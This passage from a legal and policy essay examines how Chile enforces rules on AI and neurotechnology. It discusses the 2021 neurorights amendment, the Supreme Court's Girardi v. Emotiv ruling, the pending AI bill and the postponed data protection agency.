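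Courts also help few people. If 15 of the 300 wrongly rejected applicants sue and the court corrects only their files, the other 285 get nothing. A single lawsuit did end the British visa tool for everyone, but only after five years of use, and such a case needs an organisation with money and lawyers. Routine testing would help more people sooner, if someone made the agency do it.

### Existing law and the cost of mistakes

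Much of the disagreement about a new AI law depends on whether Chile's existing laws are good enough. Amunátegui and colleagues think they largely are for dealing with bias. They see bias as a problem of unlawful data, which Chile's 2024 data protection law and 2012 anti-discrimination law already address. They would audit training data for legality rather than moral goodness, and they consider an "ethical superstructure" unnecessary.

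This works when a company uses sensitive data without permission. It works less well for group B, which faces indirect discrimination, because the 2012 anti-discrimination law did not cover that, according to Muñoz Gutiérrez. Congress could close the gap by reforming that law, without passing an AI law. The critics therefore have a point about where to legislate, but they are too optimistic about existing law.

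The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden when nobody yet knows whether a system is safe. Amunátegui and colleagues complain that risk categories place it on the innovator, who must meet a list of requirements before entering the market. If the requirements are excessive, the public loses too, because useful systems arrive late or never. Under their own proposal, the injured person bears more of the burden because she has to prove fault and damage, and the safe harbour makes fault harder to prove. One of the standards they suggest, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company could still sell software that wrongly rejects twice as many people in one group as in another. They would let the burden of proof shift in some cases, such as when a company has destroyed technical evidence.

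They acknowledge a further problem with relying on lawsuits. Digital systems often do a little harm to many people, and usually nobody has legal standing to sue or a loss large enough to make a case worthwhile. An individual right to sue has the same weakness, at least where the loss is small. They mention that consumer law already allows collective claims over small losses, and a similar procedure for automated decisions would be useful with or without a broad AI law.

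## What Chile's neurorights and AI bill show about enforcement

In 2021 Chile's Congress amended the constitution to protect people's brains from the misuse of neurotechnology. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled against a company that had stored a customer's brain recordings. Congress has also been debating an AI bill that would rely more on a regulator than on lawsuits. The amendment, the ruling and the bill allow a more practical comparison of courts, regulators and voluntary rules.

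### The 2021 amendment

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect brain activity, brain data and mental integrity. Chilean politicians took the idea largely from Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who, with colleagues, published a 2017 article in *Nature* on ethical priorities for neurotechnology and AI. Senator Guido Girardi began working with Yuste in 2019, and in October 2020 he and four other senators proposed a constitutional reform. Their motion, reproduced in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), lists five new human rights that Yuste's group wanted: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and self-determination, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms.

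The senators' draft would have barred anyone from using technology to increase, reduce or disturb a person's integrity without consent, but it also allowed legislation to limit this right. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021) point out in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* that the constitution already protected physical and psychological integrity without this exception, so the draft would have made it harder to challenge a law that allowed such interference.

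Congress replaced almost the whole text of the neurorights reform. According to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, legislators had trouble defining concepts such as "mind" and "thoughts" and settled for a more modest version. The Senate approved the details by 39 votes to none, which Belisario and his co-authors see as a sign that nobody had debated the reform properly.

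Law 21.383 of October 2021 added two sentences to article 19, number 1, of Chile's constitution. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect their lives and their physical and psychological integrity. The second requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people, and to give special protection to brain activity and the information from it.

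The amendment does not name any of the five proposed rights, define brain activity, set a penalty or say exactly who has to comply. Zaror Miralles and colleagues note that people could still invoke it through a protection action, a constitutional lawsuit they can bring when someone blocks, disturbs or threatens their exercise of certain rights. In their view, this made it even more important to specify who had duties under the amendment.

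### The missing statute

A second bill from 2020, number 13828-19, was meant to supply the details. It would require strict and specific consent to use neurotechnology and extend Chile's 2006 law on biomedical research, Law 20.120, to neuroscience. Belisario and colleagues report that the bill is still pending and unlikely to be revived.

They do not regret this, because they think the bill would harm patients. It defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and the monitoring that anaesthetists and neurosurgeons use during operations. It would also forbid using neurotechnology on patients who cannot consent. A stroke patient might therefore miss urgent treatment, and someone unable to speak or move might lose a brain-computer interface that let them communicate.

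These objections concern the bill's wording, which Congress could address by adding exceptions for emergencies and for decisions by relatives. But they also show a drawback of hard law. If a ban is badly written, a doctor who ignores it because a patient needs help risks a penalty, whereas an ethical guideline would leave the doctor free to depart from it.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

The American company Emotiv sells the Insight, a wireless headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Its software estimates states such as relaxation or stress, and recognises simple mental commands such as pushing or rotating an object. Girardi, by then a former senator, bought one online, created an Emotiv cloud account and accepted the terms. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his brain recordings. Emotiv held the recordings, and kept users' data for scientific and historical purposes.

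Girardi filed a protection action. He wanted the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy, ban sales of the Insight in Chile until it did, and have his data deleted because someone might hack, monitor or sell them.

Emotiv answered that the Insight was not a medical device, that its terms were detailed, and that it had asked for express consent to process personal and brain data, which users could withdraw at any time. It said that it anonymised and encrypted the data used for research and stored them separately, and that this turned them into statistics outside the scope of privacy law. It added that Girardi had not proved any harm. If Girardi had only had voluntary rules to rely on, the dispute would probably have ended with Emotiv's answer.

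The Santiago Court of Appeals decided the case in May 2023. Belisario and colleagues call its decision imperfect but think it could have led to a more complete and consistent analysis than the one that followed. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It found violations of the constitutional guarantees of physical and psychological integrity (article 19, number 1) and privacy (article 19, number 4). It also found that the Insight lacked some of the necessary authorisations and that no health authority had evaluated it. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and to submit the device to the Institute of Public Health for evaluation.

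This is an advantage over an ethics code. Girardi used the constitution against a foreign private company, whereas the job applicant in the earlier example might have had no claim against a private employer. Millaleo's article on internet companies left open whether hard law gives people such a claim, and in this case it did. Girardi also did not have to wait for a hacker to steal his recordings, because a protection action also covers threats to a right.

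The case is weaker evidence that ordinary people could do the same. Girardi is a doctor who had led the Senate and sponsored the amendment. Belisario and colleagues say the lawsuit was staged to legitimize the pending bill, and argue that he knowingly accepted the risk when he signed up. Their second complaint is less convincing because, as Zaror Miralles and colleagues observe, companies often know far more than their customers, and people tire of consent requests and accept standard contracts with abusive terms. A more serious limitation is that Girardi knew which device had recorded him and who had the data, while a person denied a benefit by software may know neither. The deletion order also covered only his data, although the evaluation of the headset could protect other customers.

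### What the new clause added

The Supreme Court cited article 19, number 1, which contains both the old guarantee of integrity and the new sentences about technology, so it is hard to tell how much the amendment mattered. But each part of the ruling can be compared with the rules in force before 2021.

The deletion order depended least on the amendment, because Chile's 1999 data protection law, Law 19.628, already gave people a right to have their data deleted. Belisario and colleagues argue that the court should have decided the whole case on data protection grounds. For the use of recordings in research, the court relied on Law 20.120, which also predates the amendment and requires detailed informed consent. The critics complain, though, that the court did not explain how that law applies to a company like Emotiv.

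The evaluation order had the weakest basis in existing law. According to Belisario and his co-authors, the Institute of Public Health did not think such devices needed its authorisation, and the court never identified the law that gave it this power. They say the order anticipated the pending neurorights bill. If the amendment affected the outcome, it most likely did so here, but then the court was filling in details that the constitution had left to Congress. That helped Girardi but left other companies unsure what they had to do before selling a headset.

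The critics want the law to protect people from neurotechnology but doubt that this requires a new right. Zaror Miralles and colleagues argue that brain activity must be physical or psychological, and the constitution already protected both physical and psychological integrity. They also regard brain data as sensitive personal data, which the 1999 law protected most strictly. Belisario and his co-authors compare mind-reading technology to a new weapon, which threatens the right to life without changing what that right means.

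They also see risks in adding unnecessary rights. Lawyers can support a privacy claim with treaties and decades of judgments, but would have few precedents for a separate neuroright, so people who relied on it might have less protection. Another objection is that the amendment singles out one organ, although rights belong to the whole person and mental life also depends on the rest of the body. In 2021, Zaror and her co-authors also considered many of the dangers speculative, citing a Chilean neuroscientist who said that researchers were far from decoding a thought. That objection is weaker for the Insight, because Emotiv was already collecting recordings of Girardi's brain activity and estimating his moods, even though it could not read his thoughts.

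The senators had argued the opposite in their motion, before these critics wrote. They quoted the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who held that human rights emerge gradually in response to particular struggles. They gave the example of privacy, which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis developed into a modern right in 1890. They also cited a 1983 census ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court helped turn privacy into a new right of "informational self-determination", meaning a person's power over information about them. The senators argued that existing international texts dealt with science in a scattered way and were rarely binding, and that none covered how applied science could affect physical and psychological integrity.

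These examples support the claim that rights must develop, but they don't show that Chile had to amend its constitution. The German court interpreted existing rights, as the critics recommend. The senators' better argument is about timing. They pointed out that Facebook and Microsoft had each invested a billion dollars in neurotechnology start-ups within a year, and that Elon Musk's Neuralink had shown a wireless implant recording a pig's brain. A court can interpret existing rights only when someone brings a case, which may be years after companies start selling such products.

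The amendment could also help protect anonymised recordings. Data protection law generally applies to information about an identifiable person, which is why Emotiv called its research data statistics. But the constitution now refers to information from brain activity without saying that it must identify anyone, so a judge could use this wording to protect recordings that fall outside data protection law. So far the advantage is theoretical, because the Supreme Court did not settle whether brain recordings are personal data.

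On balance, the case supports enforceable rights much more clearly than it supports new neurorights. Belisario and colleagues propose developing existing rights and adding flexible technical guidelines, including regulatory sandboxes. Emotiv could have learned from such guidelines in advance which tests its headset needed, but Girardi would still have needed a court to make the company delete his recordings.

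### The AI bill

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its AI bill, number 16821-19, in May 2024, and Congress merged it with a 2023 proposal, number 15869-19. The government's text covers companies and public bodies that develop or use AI systems, as well as importers and distributors. The Supreme Court's opinion to Congress, *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), explains how the original version would work.

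The bill follows the European model of risk-based regulation. It would ban systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk, with some exceptions. These include systems for subliminal manipulation, general social scoring, the indiscriminate collection of facial images, real-time biometric identification in public places, and assessing people's emotional states. Software like the Insight's, which estimates stress from brain recordings, might fall under this ban unless an exception applied.

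High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm health, safety, fundamental rights, consumers or the environment. Their developers and users would have to manage risks, control data quality, keep records and technical documents, and monitor the systems after release. They would also have to make the systems transparent and design them so that a person can supervise them. These requirements would help group B in the invented benefits case, because the agency would have records that someone could check. But designing a system for supervision would not give more time to the reviewer who has three minutes per file.

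For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This helps someone chatting with a customer service program, but it would not help an applicant whose file a program scores in the background. She would depend on the stricter rules for high-risk systems.

The new data protection agency would investigate violations on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could demand documents and reports, and impose fines in monthly tax units, an inflation-adjusted unit used in Chilean law. Fines could reach 20,000 units for using a banned system, 10,000 for breaking the main rules on high-risk systems, and 5,000 for failing to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Anyone harmed by an unlawful final decision, or by an unlawful decision to halt a case, would have 15 days to challenge it in an appeals court.

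In August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that President José Antonio Kast's government planned to replace the AI bill's entire text and look to the United States and Singapore for models that encourage investment. In October, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was preparing a more flexible version without risk categories. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) reported that experts warned the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

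The finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress then raised legal, technical and budgetary objections to the minister's draft, including to a tax break for technology companies, according to Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in November that a Senate committee had waited for the replacement, which never came, and then unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms. The bill was ready for a vote by the full Senate, and the provisional deadline for amendments was 4 December.

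Removing the risk categories would affect the bill's ban and its strictest duties, which apply only to systems in particular categories. A new text would need another way to decide which systems require testing, records and supervision. But the government could keep the bill's right to sue for damage, because that right does not depend on a category.

### Who could enforce the rules

The AI bill would let anyone harmed by the use of an AI system sue its developer, user, importer or distributor. They could seek compensation, an end to the harmful conduct, measures to stop the violation from continuing, and publication of the judgment at the defendant's expense. The case would move faster than an ordinary lawsuit. The Corte Suprema understood these claims to require the usual conditions for civil liability, so breaking a rule would not by itself make a defendant liable.

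She would therefore have to prove more than Girardi did, because a protection action can succeed on a threat alone. She also could not use this lawsuit only to demand an explanation or a table of error rates. A complaint to the agency might get her further, since the agency could demand the records and find the pattern. But a fine would not pay her the benefit she had lost, so she would still have to sue for it.

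Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, may give her another option. When Congress was debating it in 2021, Zaror Miralles and colleagues explained that the bill would let people object to decisions based only on automated processing. Where an exception applied, people could still ask for human intervention, give their own view and have the decision reviewed. The word "only" could let an agency avoid these requirements by saying that its hurried human reviewer had made the decision.

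The table shows who could enforce each rule if Congress passed the AI bill as introduced.

| Rule | Who could enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights to integrity and privacy | The person affected, through a protection action | In force |
| Detailed rules on neurotechnology | No one until Congress passes them | Bill pending |
| Ban on unacceptable-risk AI | The data protection agency | Bill pending |
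| Records, transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI | The data protection agency | Bill pending |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | The data protection agency | Bill pending |
| Compensation for damage caused by AI | The injured person, in a civil court | Bill pending |
| Objection to automated decisions, as drafted in 2021 | The person affected | Congress voted to delay the data law until October 2027 |

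A person could sometimes enforce the agency's rules indirectly, by showing that a violation had harmed her. If a company kept poor records but she could not prove that this harmed her, only the agency could act.

That is a problem because the agency does not exist yet. The data law was due to take effect in December 2026, but 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported in November that Congress had approved a delay until 15 October 2027, partly because no one had set up the agency. The 1999 law would continue to apply until then. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explained in October that the proposal would give companies and public bodies more time to adapt without changing the law's substantive duties.

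The delay may be sensible, since a right to complain is of little use if nobody can handle the complaint. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the bill also brings forward the appointment of the agency's council, and that the government expects the agency to set criteria for applying the law before October 2027. An opinion column, El Mostrador's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), argued that the reform's success would depend on turning its provisions into effective guarantees, regardless of when it took effect. The agency would need lawyers for this, and if Congress also made it responsible for enforcing the AI bill, it would need people who can test software.
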